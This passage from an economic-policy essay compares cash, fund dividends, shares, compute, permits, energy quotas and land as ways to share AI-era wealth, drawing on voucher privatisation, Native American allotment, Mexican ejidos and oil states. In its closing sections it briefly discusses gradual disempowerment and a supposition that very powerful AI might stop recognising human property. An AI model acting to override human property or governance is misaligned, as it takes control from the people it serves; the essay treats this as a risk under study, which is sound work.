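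| 5% of Anthropic, among 340 million Americans | $100 billion | $294 | $12 |
| 50% of Anthropic, among 340 million Americans | $1 trillion | $2,940 | $118 |
| One SpaceX share for each child | $10.5 billion | $146 | $6 |

Anthropic's fund could be larger than Alaska's, but the United States has more than 500 times as many people as Alaska has dividend recipients. Musk would have to give Maria about 470 SpaceX shares to provide the $2,740 a year used in earlier examples. Paying every American the same annual amount would take a fund of about $23 trillion, more than ten times as large as Norway's.

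At AI companies' present size, even a large stake in one would replace only a tiny part of people's wages. A fund could replace more if these companies became far more valuable or if it owned part of many of them. But growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay anyone.

### Money from a resource without a right to it

All these funds give people money that a resource or company has earned, or services bought with that money. An Alaskan cannot collect a barrel of oil, and someone with a SpaceX share cannot demand an hour on the company's computers. If a shortage made compute or electricity very expensive, the funds' payments might not buy enough of it, though shares in the companies selling it would probably rise.

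People who hold shares in a diversified fund do not have to predict which resource will stay valuable. Alaska's dividend would have been much less reliable if its fund had held only oil. The fund's managers invested part of each year's oil royalties in thousands of other assets, without selling any of the state's future oil. Those assets will still earn income after the oilfields run dry. A fund that began with AI shares could gradually diversify in the same way.

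A broad fund would also own software and hardware companies, so its income would depend less on which of them kept the profits from AI. A gift of shares in one company leaves people exposed to that company's failure. For example, a child with a single SpaceX share has no protection if Anthropic or a Chinese rival takes SpaceX's business.

### Would a state regulate companies it profits from?

Governments already receive part of AI companies' profits through taxes. The US corporate tax rate is 21%, so the government takes $21 of every $100 in profit. If it also owned 5% of a company and received its share of the remaining $79, its total would rise to about $25. With a 50% stake, the total would be $60.50. A safety rule that reduced AI companies' profits by $10 billion would then cost the government about $2.5 billion with a 5% stake and $6 billion with a 50% stake. The 5% stake would barely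 change the government's incentives, but the 50% stake might change them significantly.

The tobacco industry gives reason for concern that governments may protect an industry whose payments they receive. In 1998 tobacco companies agreed to make yearly payments to American states to settle lawsuits that state attorneys general had brought over the cost of treating smokers. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict in another case. The company warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states, and many of the attorneys general supported a smaller bond.

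The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, had a more direct conflict of interest. It collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies and also enforced safety rules on their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill, the government split the agency so that different officials handled revenue and safety. In 2004, Norway had separated its offshore safety regulator from the agency that manages its oil resources.

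The same tension has already appeared with AI chips. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there and that the government would take 25% of the revenue. That revenue gives later governments a financial reason to keep allowing the sales, even if it did not cause the decision.

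Even Norway, whose fund has strict ethical rules, has been reluctant to give up its shares in large technology companies. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the process for excluding companies on ethical grounds while experts reviewed the rules. The government had worried that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the biggest American technology companies, which made up a large part of the fund's value.

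On the other hand, a state with voting shares could learn about risks from inside a company and push for caution without passing a law. A fund that owned part of the whole economy would also lose money if an AI accident damaged other businesses, so it would have less reason to protect AI companies at everyone else's expense. But shares without votes would give the state income but no influence, and a fund that held only AI companies would gain from almost anything that raised their profits.

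Direct gifts of shares could change what voters want as well as what governments want. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, but payments can win goodwill without either. Families who own shares, or expect to receive more, might oppose rules that would lower the share price. One share worth $146 would probably change few votes, but Maria would need 470 shares to get her $2,740 a year, so she would lose much more if the price fell.

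## Does forbidding sale keep claims widely held?

Equal gifts of shares, land or compute stay equal only while people keep them. If the law allows sale, people who need money at once will usually sell first, and they will sell to people with money to spare.

Suppose Maria has a claim that pays $2,740 a year indefinitely. An investor who wants a 4% return would pay up to $68,500 for it. But Maria has an urgent bill and can borrow only at 30% interest. Borrowing $9,100 would cost her about $2,740 a year in interest alone, so she would do better to sell the claim for anything above $9,100. If she can find only one buyer, she may have to accept much less than $68,500. Competition among buyers could bring the price close to that, but the claim would still pass to an investor.

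Even infrequent sales add up. Imagine 1,000 people with one claim each, and suppose that every year 5% of those who still have theirs sell to a group of ten investors:

| Years | People who still have their claim | People who have sold | Claims per investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 774 | 226 | 23 |
| 10 | 599 | 401 | 40 |
| 20 | 358 | 642 | 64 |
| 40 | 129 | 871 | 87 |

In the example, about 64% of holders have sold their claims after 20 years. If only 1% sold each year, the figure would be 18%. The example assumes that nobody buys a claim back and that the rate never changes, but sales might slow once the neediest people had sold. Each sale might also be sensible for the person who makes it. The main argument for a ban is that the sales together leave ten investors with nearly two thirds of the claims.

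### Privatisation vouchers

From 1992, Russia gave about 144 million citizens saleable vouchers, each with a face value of about $25, for shares in state companies, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. They had until July 1994 to exchange the vouchers for shares in their employer, use them to bid at public auctions or hand them to an investment fund. As prices soared, millions of people sold their vouchers for quick cash at street kiosks.

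Near the end of the programme, a poll reported in The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* found that 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers, 12% had given them away, 12% had done nothing with them, and only 46% had invested them.

The programme created many owners at first. The World Bank counted 40 million new shareholders in nearly 9,500 large companies by February 1994. But in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) found that by 2003, 22 business groups controlled 42% of the jobs and 39% of the sales at the roughly 1,700 large firms surveyed. The ten largest owners held 60% of the stock market by value, compared with less than 30% in every large country in continental Europe.

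Some of these owners had bought vouchers from the public. Kakha Bendukidze collected many and used them to buy a controlling stake in Uralmash, an engineering company, for a fraction of its later value.

But voucher sales explain only part of the concentration. Employees and managers could buy shares in closed sales, at much lower prices than the public paid at auction. As a result, investment funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but got only 5.7% of the privatised companies, according to Galbi Think's *Voucher Privatization Funds*. In the mid-1990s the government also let a few bankers take over large oil and metals companies through auctions that the bankers ran themselves. Those shares had belonged to the state, so citizens never had the chance to sell them. At other companies, controlling owners issued new shares to shrink everyone else's stake. A ban on selling vouchers would have stopped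 Bendukidze but none of these other methods.

Concentrated ownership may have had some economic benefits. Guriev and Rachinsky estimate that in 2002 productivity grew about 8 percentage points faster in the oligarchs' firms than in firms with other private Russian owners, though they found no significant difference in earlier years.

In Czechoslovakia, most people gave their vouchers to investment funds. Fewer than a million people had registered for the scheme by the original deadline at the end of 1991, according to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*. The Harvard Fund, which had no connection with the university, then promised to buy back investors' shares at a guaranteed price. Other funds copied it, and people rushed to register. *Investment Privatization* reports that funds received 72% of the voucher points in the first round. By 1996, about 15 funds owned two thirds of the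 shares on the Prague Stock Exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996).

Ownership of individual companies became more concentrated too. Kočenda and Valachy (2002), in *Firm Ownership Structures*, followed 645 Czech companies from the voucher scheme. The largest owner's average stake rose from 39% in 1996 to 52% in 1999. In a smaller group of companies outside the scheme, it rose from 33% to 38%.

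Czech citizens who put their vouchers into funds could keep their investments and still have no influence, because the fund managers cast the votes. Some also lost their money. A Czech court later convicted Viktor Kožený, founder of the Harvard funds, of defrauding their shareholders.

### Land that lost its protection

A ban on sale lasts only as long as the law behind it. In 133 BC the Roman politician Tiberius Gracchus passed a law that barred any man from occupying more than 500 iugera (about 310 acres) of public land, with an extra allowance for sons. The state would take back the excess and give it to poor citizens in small plots that they could not sell. A group of senators and their supporters killed Gracchus the same year, but the distribution went ahead.

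The historian Appian, who wrote nearly three centuries later, says that a new law allowed sales soon after Gracchus's brother Gaius died in 121 BC, and that rich men at once began to buy the plots or find excuses to seize them. According to Appian, a second law then stopped the distribution and let the occupiers of public land keep it if they paid a rent, which the state would share among the people. A third law abolished the rent. Poor Romans therefore lost their protection against buyers and then the payment meant to compensate them. Nobody knows how many plots changed hands, and historians disagree about how far small farming had already declined.

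Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the US government divided much of the land that Native American nations held in common. A head of household received 160 acres. The government kept legal title in trust for 25 years, during which the family could not sell or lease the land without federal approval, as the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* explains. After that, the family would receive full title.

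The Burke Act of 1906 let officials end this protection early by granting full title to anyone they considered "competent". Full title made the land taxable. HowStuffWorks reports that officials often granted it without the owner's knowledge, and that white buyers waited for the land to be auctioned when the owner failed to pay the tax.

Native Americans had 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million by 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. EBSCO notes that the government declared about 60 million acres "excess" after dividing up the reservations and disposed of this land to outsiders. That transfer, rather than sales by families, accounts for most of the loss. HowStuffWorks puts later losses at 27 million acres, a little under a third of the total loss. A permanent ban on sale might have prevented many of those later losses, but it could not have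 protected land that the government took before families received it.

### What the ban cost

In 1934 Congress stopped the division of reservations into plots and kept the land still in trust there indefinitely. By then about half of the plots had full title. As a result, some families could sell their land while neighbours who had started with similar land could not.

Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images from 1974 to 2012 to compare land use on the two kinds of plot. Officials had chosen who received full title, so a simple comparison might have reflected better land or more experienced farmers. The researchers therefore compared plots within areas two miles square, where they found no difference in land quality. They also used the fact that younger children had received their plots later and so were less likely to get full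 title before 1934, whatever their skill as farmers.

Dippel and colleagues found that plots with full title were 13% more likely to have buildings and had 35% more land under cultivation. One reason is that banks will not accept land as security for a loan if they cannot sell it. Another is that the heirs to trust land own it jointly and cannot divide it. If every owner leaves a plot to three children, it has 81 owners after four generations, and they have to agree before anyone can build on it.

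An earlier version of the paper estimates that full title added between $156,000 and $762,000 to the value of a 160-acre plot. It also finds that the two kinds of plot had equally little development in 1974, and that the whole gap in development appeared afterwards, as reservations moved from farming into manufacturing, tourism and services.

These comparisons measure how people use the land and do not show who benefits. If a settler bought a plot at a tax auction and his grandchildren built a shop on it, the shop counts as development but brings nothing to the family that first received the land.

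Tribes cannot freely sell the land they own collectively, yet building there has increased since 1974 at about the same rate as on land with full title, and faster than on individual trust plots. This suggests that much of the shortfall on those plots comes from splitting each one among many heirs, since a tribal government can decide what to do with a field without consulting 81 co-owners.

Mexico's ban on sale caused a different problem, because it came with a duty to farm. Between 1914 and 1992 the government took land from large estates and gave it to communities called ejidos, whose members each received a plot to cultivate. Members could not sell or rent out their plots or hire workers to farm them, and anyone who left a plot uncultivated for two years in a row could lose it (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015, *Delinking Land Rights from Land Use*). Some people traded land illegally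 anyway. The rules also gave officials power over farmers, and some political scientists argue that the ruling party wanted to keep the farmers dependent.

A reform in 1992 removed most of these restrictions. *Mexico's land certification program*, by Gonzalez-Navarro, de Janvry and Sadoulet, reports that over the next 14 years the government issued certificates of ownership to more than 3.6 million families, on land covering about half of Mexico. Members could now rent out their plots or sell them to one another, and a community could vote to let outsiders buy.

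De Janvry and colleagues compared ejidos that received certificates early with those that received them later. Certificates made a household 28% more likely to have a member who had moved away, an increase of 1.5 percentage points from an average of 5.3%. Farms became 5–10% larger while the total cultivated area hardly changed, so fewer people were farming about the same amount of land. Households also spent more on non-food items. Many people had apparently stayed on their farms only to avoid losing them.

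A compute or energy claim could avoid this problem if people kept it when they moved house and did not have to use it themselves. Under full automation, people would also have less need to move for work. Joint inheritance would not cause the same difficulty either, because half of a share in a fund pays half of the dividend. But banks would still refuse to lend against a claim they could not sell.

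### Shares that people can trade but not cash in

Alaska Natives own companies whose shares they cannot sell. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations. Around 80,000 people became shareholders, most with 100 shares in a regional corporation. The law originally banned sales for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and take control of the land. In 1987 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation has lifted it.

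The ban has kept the companies in Native hands for more than 50 years, but the shares have become unequal. Children born after 1971 received shares only if they inherited them, a relative gave them some or the corporation voted to issue more. If one shareholder has a single child and another has five, the only child may inherit 100 shares and each of the five only 20.

A ban on sale also leaves shareholders with few ways to respond to poor management. They can vote out the directors, but they cannot sell their shares, and there is no market price that might reveal a problem early. The economist Steve Colt estimated that the regional corporations lost about $760 million on their own businesses between 1973 and 1993, roughly 80% of the cash they had started with. Several have since become large and profitable, partly because of advantages in bidding for federal contracts.

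John Roemer, an American economist, designed a stock market in which shares have prices but nobody can sell them for money. Growiec and colleagues, who want basic capital to be non-transferable, note that his design resembles current proposals. In the version in Roemer's *A Future for Socialism* (1994), every citizen receives the same number of coupons on reaching adulthood and uses them to buy shares, usually through a mutual fund. People can trade shares for other shares at prices set in coupons, but they cannot exchange shares or coupons for money. Dividends are paid in ordinary money. When people die, their holdings return to the state, which gives new coupons to the next generation.

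Suppose Maria spends 1,000 coupons on 100 shares in a chip company. If the price rises from 10 coupons to 15, she can exchange her shares for 1,500 coupons' worth of shares in other companies. A billionaire cannot buy her out, because he also started with 1,000 coupons and cannot buy shares with money. Some people would still end up with more through skill or luck, but they could not pass the difference on to their children.

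Roemer's rule would still let a company sell its data centres and pay out the money as one large dividend, which would turn its shareholders' coupons into cash and leave the shares worthless. Older shareholders would gain the most, since the state would soon take their shares back. Regulators could limit dividends, but a company in a shrinking industry may have good reasons to return its capital. No country has tried Roemer's system.

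### Ways round a ban

A long lease can amount to a sale. At 5% interest, someone who leases out land for 99 years and takes all the rent in advance gives up 99% of the land's value, while a five-year lease gives up only about 22%. A law against selling land therefore also needs to limit the length of leases.

People can also borrow against future income. A company might offer Maria $13,000 today for her next ten annual payments of $2,740, which amounts to a loan at about 16.5% interest. If the state will pay only Maria and courts refuse to enforce the deal, she could take the $13,000 and keep the payments too, so few companies would make the offer. But a lender might still ask permission to withdraw money from her bank account on the day each payment arrives, so the law would have to forbid that as well.

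Voting rights need separate protection. A shareholder who cannot sell may still let someone else vote on their behalf, as the Czechs did when they joined investment funds. The law could end every such arrangement after a year, so that people would have to choose a representative again.

Repeal is harder to guard against, because the people a ban protects may want to end it. If the law let Maria sell her claim, she could have up to $68,500 straight away, so a politician who promised to "unlock" everyone's wealth might be very popular. A constitution offers only limited protection. Mexico's contained the rule that members had to farm their land, but the government amended it in 1992. Under the more cautious arrangement Congress gave Alaska Natives, each corporation's ban continues unless its own shareholders vote to end it, so if one group makes a mistake, the others keep their protection.

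### Selling a year at a time

Lawmakers have options between free sale and a complete ban. They could let people sell each year's income but not the claim that produces it, make unused rights expire, limit how many claims one person may own, or periodically take back and redistribute all the claims.

| Rule | The most Maria can sell | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Free sale | The whole claim, worth $68,500 | A few buyers may collect most of the claims |
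| Sale of each year's income only | $2,740 | Buyers cannot plan far ahead |
| New claims for everyone every ten years | Up to ten years' income, worth about $22,200 | Holders invest less as the date approaches |
| A limit of ten claims per person | The whole claim, for whatever permitted buyers will pay | Rich people may buy through relatives or companies |

Limits on holdings do not protect the individual seller. In the example with 1,000 claims, a limit of ten per person would guarantee at least 100 owners, but the other 900 people could still end up with nothing. Expiry stops buyers from stockpiling rights while they are cheap and holding them back in a shortage, but it does not prevent people from selling their rights.

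Periodic reissue is an old idea. The biblical law of the jubilee returned land to the original families every 50 years and set the price of a plot by the number of harvests left until then, so the buyer was in effect paying for a lease. Many scholars doubt that anyone ever enforced the law. Reissue also includes people born since the last distribution, a group that Alaska's Native corporations have had trouble including.

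Selling a year at a time suits compute well, because buyers cannot hoard chip time and someone who sold all of this year's hours would receive a new allotment next year. But companies that build data centres often want customers to commit for several years. A public agency could combine citizens' hours and sell part of the total on longer contracts. It could predict roughly how many people would want to sell each year without knowing which ones, and people who wanted to use their own hours could draw on the rest.

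Annual permits would also work for energy. They would need to expire, or a large company could buy permits in a mild year and profit from them in a cold one. A few months' grace would reduce the risk of a rush at the end of December.

Land is harder to divide in this way, since few people will build a house on a plot they might lose in a year. A 30-year lease would give a builder more confidence, but at 5% interest it would transfer about 77% of the land's value if the tenant paid in advance. Collecting the rent yearly would largely prevent this, because the owner could not spend decades of income at once. A community could own the land, lease out the plots and divide each year's rent equally among its members. Individual owners could instead be allowed to sell only to other members, up to a limit, as Mexican farmers could under the first stage of the 1992 reform. Frye suggests a gradual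 process like Mexico's for Native American trust land, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property Rights, Land Use and Economic Development* (2023).

A yearly cash payment is difficult to sell in advance if the law bars people from borrowing against it. An inalienable compute claim would give people much the same protection, since holders could sell this year's chip-hours but not those of future years. Forbidding sale therefore does not make a resource claim more widely held than a basic income would be. Lawmakers need such a ban mainly for shares, land titles and other lasting claims, which people could otherwise lose permanently in a single bad year.

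## Would resource claims limit the concentration of power better than cash?

A ban on selling claims can keep them in many hands, but the holders may still have no influence over whoever runs the machines. Their influence depends on what the claim distributes. Cash distributes income, and company shares also distribute ownership. A few claims would distribute the ability to stop production that other people want to continue.

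Workers can already withhold their labor, so a factory owner who cuts wages too far risks a strike, which costs the owner money every day. Under full automation, people who lived on cash would have nothing similar to withhold. If Maria refused her $2,740 a year in protest, only she would suffer.

A claim can give people ownership without the power to stop the machines, or that power without ownership. Growiec and colleagues point out that permits and capital taxes leave the machines with a small group of owners and spread only the proceeds, while universal basic capital spreads ownership. But citizens who held the permits could withhold them to stop machines they did not own, while someone with non-voting shares in a chip company could not stop any machines.

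### Governments that no longer need workers

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money and can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more. If AI did the work, the government's money would come from AI companies, and better schools would not increase it. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse".

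Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take similar shares from AI companies elsewhere as a sign that the curse had begun.

Governments also need people to carry out their orders, and even a dictator's soldiers, police and officials can refuse, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). AI systems could replace these people, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Each company and ministry might replace people to save money or keep up with its rivals, so this could happen without a coup or a rogue AI.

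Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could solve the problem of income while giving the state more power over people. A government that needs its citizens' taxes has to keep their cooperation. If citizens lived on government payments instead, they would have to keep the government's goodwill. This applies equally to a basic income and to electricity or compute from a public agency.

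*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But a political crisis might interrupt the process while people still have enough power to bargain.

How much an elite would share could depend on how much it feared a revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that shares just enough to prevent one. In a simplified version, let p be the chance that a revolt succeeds, G what each person would gain from success and C what each would lose by taking part. The smallest payment that prevents a revolt is then:

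T = pG − C

Suppose G is $60,000 and C is $8,000. If a revolt has a 30% chance of success, the elite has to pay each person $10,000. If drones and surveillance cut that chance to 15%, the elite has to pay each person only $1,000, and at 10% it doesn't have to pay anything.

The threat of revolt also comes and goes, so people have little reason to trust what an elite promises during a crisis. *Crisis without Collapse* argues that elites make such promises credible by building them into institutions, such as the right to vote or a constitutional right to benefits. This is a reason for people to secure any claim, in cash or in kind, before they lose their bargaining power. The theory is hard to test because an elite that always concedes enough never faces a revolt.

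### What oil-rich countries show

Governments with a lot of oil can already live on its revenue instead of their citizens' work, and they have treated their citizens very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, according to figures that Drago and Laine quote. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) includes Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Oman's child mortality figures make that hard to believe.

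Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that Oman's rulers used welfare to win people over because they feared the rebels who threatened the regime in the 1960s and 1970s. They also tested the idea on oil-rich and oil-poor countries around the world.

If Oman's government was generous out of fear, its example gives little reason to expect similar generosity from a government enriched by AI. Drago and Laine expect that a government with advanced surveillance and armed drones could detect most threats early and defeat the rest. It could also return to repression once a threat had passed. They are more hopeful about countries that are democratic before the money arrives, like Norway. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

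Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Simple comparisons between countries can mislead, since a country may depend on oil because bad government has kept other industries from growing. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead tracked changes within each country, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals.

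Andersen and Ross replied that the relationship changed in the 1970s, when many governments took over oil production from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the money. After that, they argue, oil did make authoritarian countries less likely to become democratic. Ross (2013) concludes in a review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that there is robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, which is a narrower claim than that oil destroys democracies.

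If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters whether the state itself collects the money. Under an authoritarian government, a public fund that owned AI companies could then be more dangerous than private ownership. The oil evidence gives less reason for concern in an established democracy.

AI could weaken citizens more than oil has, because oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, and their oil will eventually run out. But the effect could also be smaller, because the leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, which was a rich democracy long before it had AI.

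Research on oil also gives some support to paying people cash. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict more effectively than transfers to local governments. Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* argues that self-interested rulers might sometimes agree to such payments. But people in these cases still had some ability to fight or work, which full automation might take away.

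### Could people switch off machines instead of going on strike?

Trammell and Ho suggest that control of capital could replace the strike. Industrialisation brought workers into cities and made more of them literate, which made it easier for them to organise and demand political rights. Once robots did all the work, people would lose the power to strike. But if citizens owned machines fitted with the kill switches described earlier, they could withhold capital as strikers withhold labour.

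The effect of such a strike would depend on which input was scarce. In the earlier example of an economy with 1 unit of hardware and 99 units of cognitive input, switching off a tenth of the hardware would reduce output by about 10%, while withholding a tenth of the cognitive input would reduce it by only 0.1%. A strike by people who controlled chips or robots would therefore do far more damage than one by people who controlled software.

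Other owners could also replace the idle machines. If the number of machines quadrupled every year, as the number of robots might in Plan A, the owners of the other nine tenths would make up the loss in about four weeks. Human workers are harder to replace because raising and training them takes years. Citizens would have more lasting power if they controlled something slow to build, such as an advanced chip factory, or held permits legally required for every replacement.

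Strikers would need something to live on, because switching off a machine stops its owner's income as well as the work it does for others. People without savings could not hold out for long. Anyone who broke the strike would earn more than usual, because the machines still running would be in greater demand. Unions deal with similar problems through strike pay and pressure on strikebreakers, and citizens would need equivalents.

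The switches would be hard to protect. The company that operated a machine could disconnect its switch, and a government could send soldiers to guard the building. Engineers could instead design machines to stop unless they received a new digital approval every month, so that blocking the signal would not keep them running. To prevent one owner from closing a hospital, the system could keep approving essential machines until a quarter of their owners objected. But Trammell and Ho warn that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if designed badly. A minority with enough switches could also threaten a shutdown to extort everyone else, and hackers could try to trigger one.

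Trammell and Ho think the worry behind the switches may be too fatalistic. Developed countries already pay large sums to people whose work has little market value, including elderly, disabled and destitute people. Nothing prevents a society from continuing these payments indefinitely.

Pensions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Most pensioners paid taxes for decades, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to need one. Payments to people who have never been able to work are a better comparison, but they come from societies where most other adults still work and pay taxes. No country has tried to support everybody in an economy that needed almost nobody's labour.

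Trammell and Ho also explain how payments could continue without goodwill. A rich person who evades tax faces a legal system funded by other rich people's taxes, and those people keep paying because they would be punished too if they stopped. Robot owners could enforce payments to everyone else in the same way. But the recipients would play no part in the enforcement, so they could do little if the owners agreed among themselves to stop paying.

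Even if control makes people safer, they could in principle buy it with cash. Trammell and Ho's best argument for handing it out directly is that one person's control may also protect others. They compare this to the American founders' belief that widespread gun ownership protected neighbours as well as owners. If a voting share gave Maria $1 worth of protection and her fellow citizens another $10 worth between them, she might not pay an extra $2 for it, although the country would gain if she did. A government could solve this by giving everyone voting shares. How much protection the shares would provide depends on whether ownership brings control.

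### Ownership without control

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that resource claims would limit the concentration of power for long. Millidge considers a peaceful future in which people own all the capital at first but independent AI agents do more and more of the work. He compares these owners to the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Factories and railways then created new fortunes, mostly for other people, and landowners lost their dominance even in countries that had no political revolution.

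Part of the explanation is that existing owners' share of the economy shrinks if others capture some of the new wealth in each round of growth. Suppose existing owners capture a fraction c of the new wealth each round, and each round makes the old wealth negligible. After n rounds, their share is c^n. If c is 99%, their share falls to half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real figure for c today is probably below 50%, and at 50% the original owners would have about 3% after five rounds.

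Buying a little of everything would slow this decline but might not stop it. Much of the growth in a period of rapid change comes from new companies, which ordinary investors often cannot buy shares in until they are large. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so people can own a company for years without really directing it. Millidge expects AI managers to widen that gap.

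This is a weakness of giving citizens shares in today's AI companies. A claim that applies to every user of a resource would have less of this problem. If every company had to buy a permit for each robot, a company founded next year would owe citizens money just as existing companies would. A tax that funded a basic income would also apply to new companies, as long as the government could collect it. Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because companies would have to buy the permits before building anything.

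The aristocrats are a mixed example. In comments on the LessWrong copy of Millidge's essay, one reader points out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others reply that this leaves out the families who lost their land or their lives. A declining share of a fast-growing economy could provide a comfortable income, and Millidge expects that most people might live very well, but it would not keep them in charge.

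Another commenter thinks people would keep most of their capital if they could build competitive AI systems that reliably managed it in their interests. The strength of Millidge's argument therefore depends partly on whether developers can make AI systems trustworthy, which no scheme for sharing out resources can settle.

Wealthy people might be a greater threat to most people's ownership than AI agents. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, notes that a small fraction of humans would still own valuable assets by default and earn large incomes from them. Everyone else could lose power to those people long before humans as a group lost it to AI.

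Millidge's argument assumes that courts continue to uphold property rights. If they do not, or if nobody with enough force is willing to defend those rights, every claim in this comparison could fail. A commenter suggests that very powerful AI might set up a system that does not recognise human property, and Growiec and colleagues accept that their own policies would then become irrelevant. Human governments can also ignore title, as they did when soldiers removed freed families from Sherman's land.

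### When a claim makes people more dependent

A claim in kind could give people less freedom than cash. Once Maria is paid, she can spend the money without asking the payer's permission. Weeks points out that she could even donate it to a campaign against the people whose taxes funded it. If 10 million people each gave 1% of a $2,740 payment, they would raise $274 million. Rich opponents might raise more, but they could not stop the donations by changing a company's terms of service.

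Every use of compute in a data centre goes through the supplier. Irwin and colleagues report that large cloud companies already record how much compute customers use and what type of work it does. They want these companies to help governments collect a tax on tokens by keeping records and enforcing the tax, while protecting privacy. But a less scrupulous government could use the same kind of records to find people who used their allotment to organise protests, and cut off their access.

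Cash can carry conditions too. A government can stop paying people who miss an appointment, and it can order banks to freeze people's accounts. Digital money that worked only in approved shops would have most of the weaknesses of a voucher. Ordinary cash has the advantage that it leaves the payer's control once it is paid, and people can save some of it in case payments stop.

Energy records reveal less about what people think than records of their AI use would, but a smart meter can show when someone is at home. A household that depends on a single grid also cannot easily protest against whoever controls it. Measures such as a choice of suppliers and a rule that payments or electricity must continue until a court has heard the case could reduce these dangers, and they would also protect recipients of cash.

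### How the claims compare

Five questions help show how much power a claim would give its holders. Who can cancel it? Would people notice if it were cancelled? Can holders use it without the issuer's help? Can they hurt the owners of machines by withholding it together? Can a rich buyer collect everyone's claims? The answers below assume that courts work and that the law allows claims to be sold, unless the table says otherwise.

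| | Who can cancel it, and would people notice? | Can holders use it without the issuer? | Can they withhold it together? | Can a rich buyer collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The legislature. A cut is obvious, but slow growth is not | No, someone has to make each payment | No, refusing money stops no machines | Not if the law bars people from selling future payments |
| Fund dividend | The legislature, as in Alaska. A smaller payment is obvious | No, the fund has to pay | Only if the fund votes its shares as citizens wish | Not if people cannot sell their stake |
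| Personal shares | Hard to cancel, but a company can issue new shares or pay no dividend, which is easier to miss | Partly. Holders can vote but need the company to pay | Yes, at shareholder meetings, if the shares carry votes | Yes, as happened with Russian vouchers |
| Compute in a company's data centre | The operator, within seconds. Slower service is hard to notice | No | Hardly, because the operator can sell idle hours to others | Yes, though yearly expiry prevents hoarding |
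| Compute at home | Police could seize it or the maker could lock it. Either is obvious | Mostly, given power and a model to run | Yes, but home chips would be a small part of the supply | Yes, equipment is easy to sell |
| Permits | The legislature. Abolition is obvious, but extra permits are not | No, they are worthless unless the state enforces them | Yes, if unlicensed machines really have to stop | Yes, though yearly expiry limits this |
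| Energy quotas | The legislature or grid operator. A power cut is obvious, but extra quotas are not | No, someone has to supply the energy | Yes, if data centres have to buy quotas | Yes, though yearly expiry limits this |
| Household solar power | The state could seize panels, which is obvious. A utility could pay less for surplus power | Yes, with a battery and suitable wiring | Hardly, because data centres have other power | Yes, but a buyer would need millions of roofs |
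| Land | The state, by compulsory purchase or force. Both are obvious | Mostly, though farming needs equipment | Only where machines need that particular land | Yes, unless the law limits holdings |

Cash does worst on withholding. It does reasonably well on visibility, except that a payment can shrink relative to the economy without anyone voting to cut it. If a basic income starts at 20% of national income and grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 10%, it falls to about 8% of national income after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than the economy in this way. Shares in a broad fund, or a right to a fixed fraction of a resource's income, would avoid the yearly argument over how fast the payment should rise.

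A right to compute in a company's data centre gives people less political power than cash. If a million people refused to use their compute in protest, the company would have more to sell. A public operator would answer to voters, but it could cut people off as quickly as a company could.

A chip at home is more independent, because it could run a downloaded model that no company can change. People could use it to get advice or write to one another even when a company or government wanted to stop them. But it would give them little power over the wider economy. If each of 130 million American households had one H100, they would control less than 3% of the 5 billion H100-equivalents in Plan A's American economy of 2032. Home chips would also need replacing, and their makers could add a remote lock.

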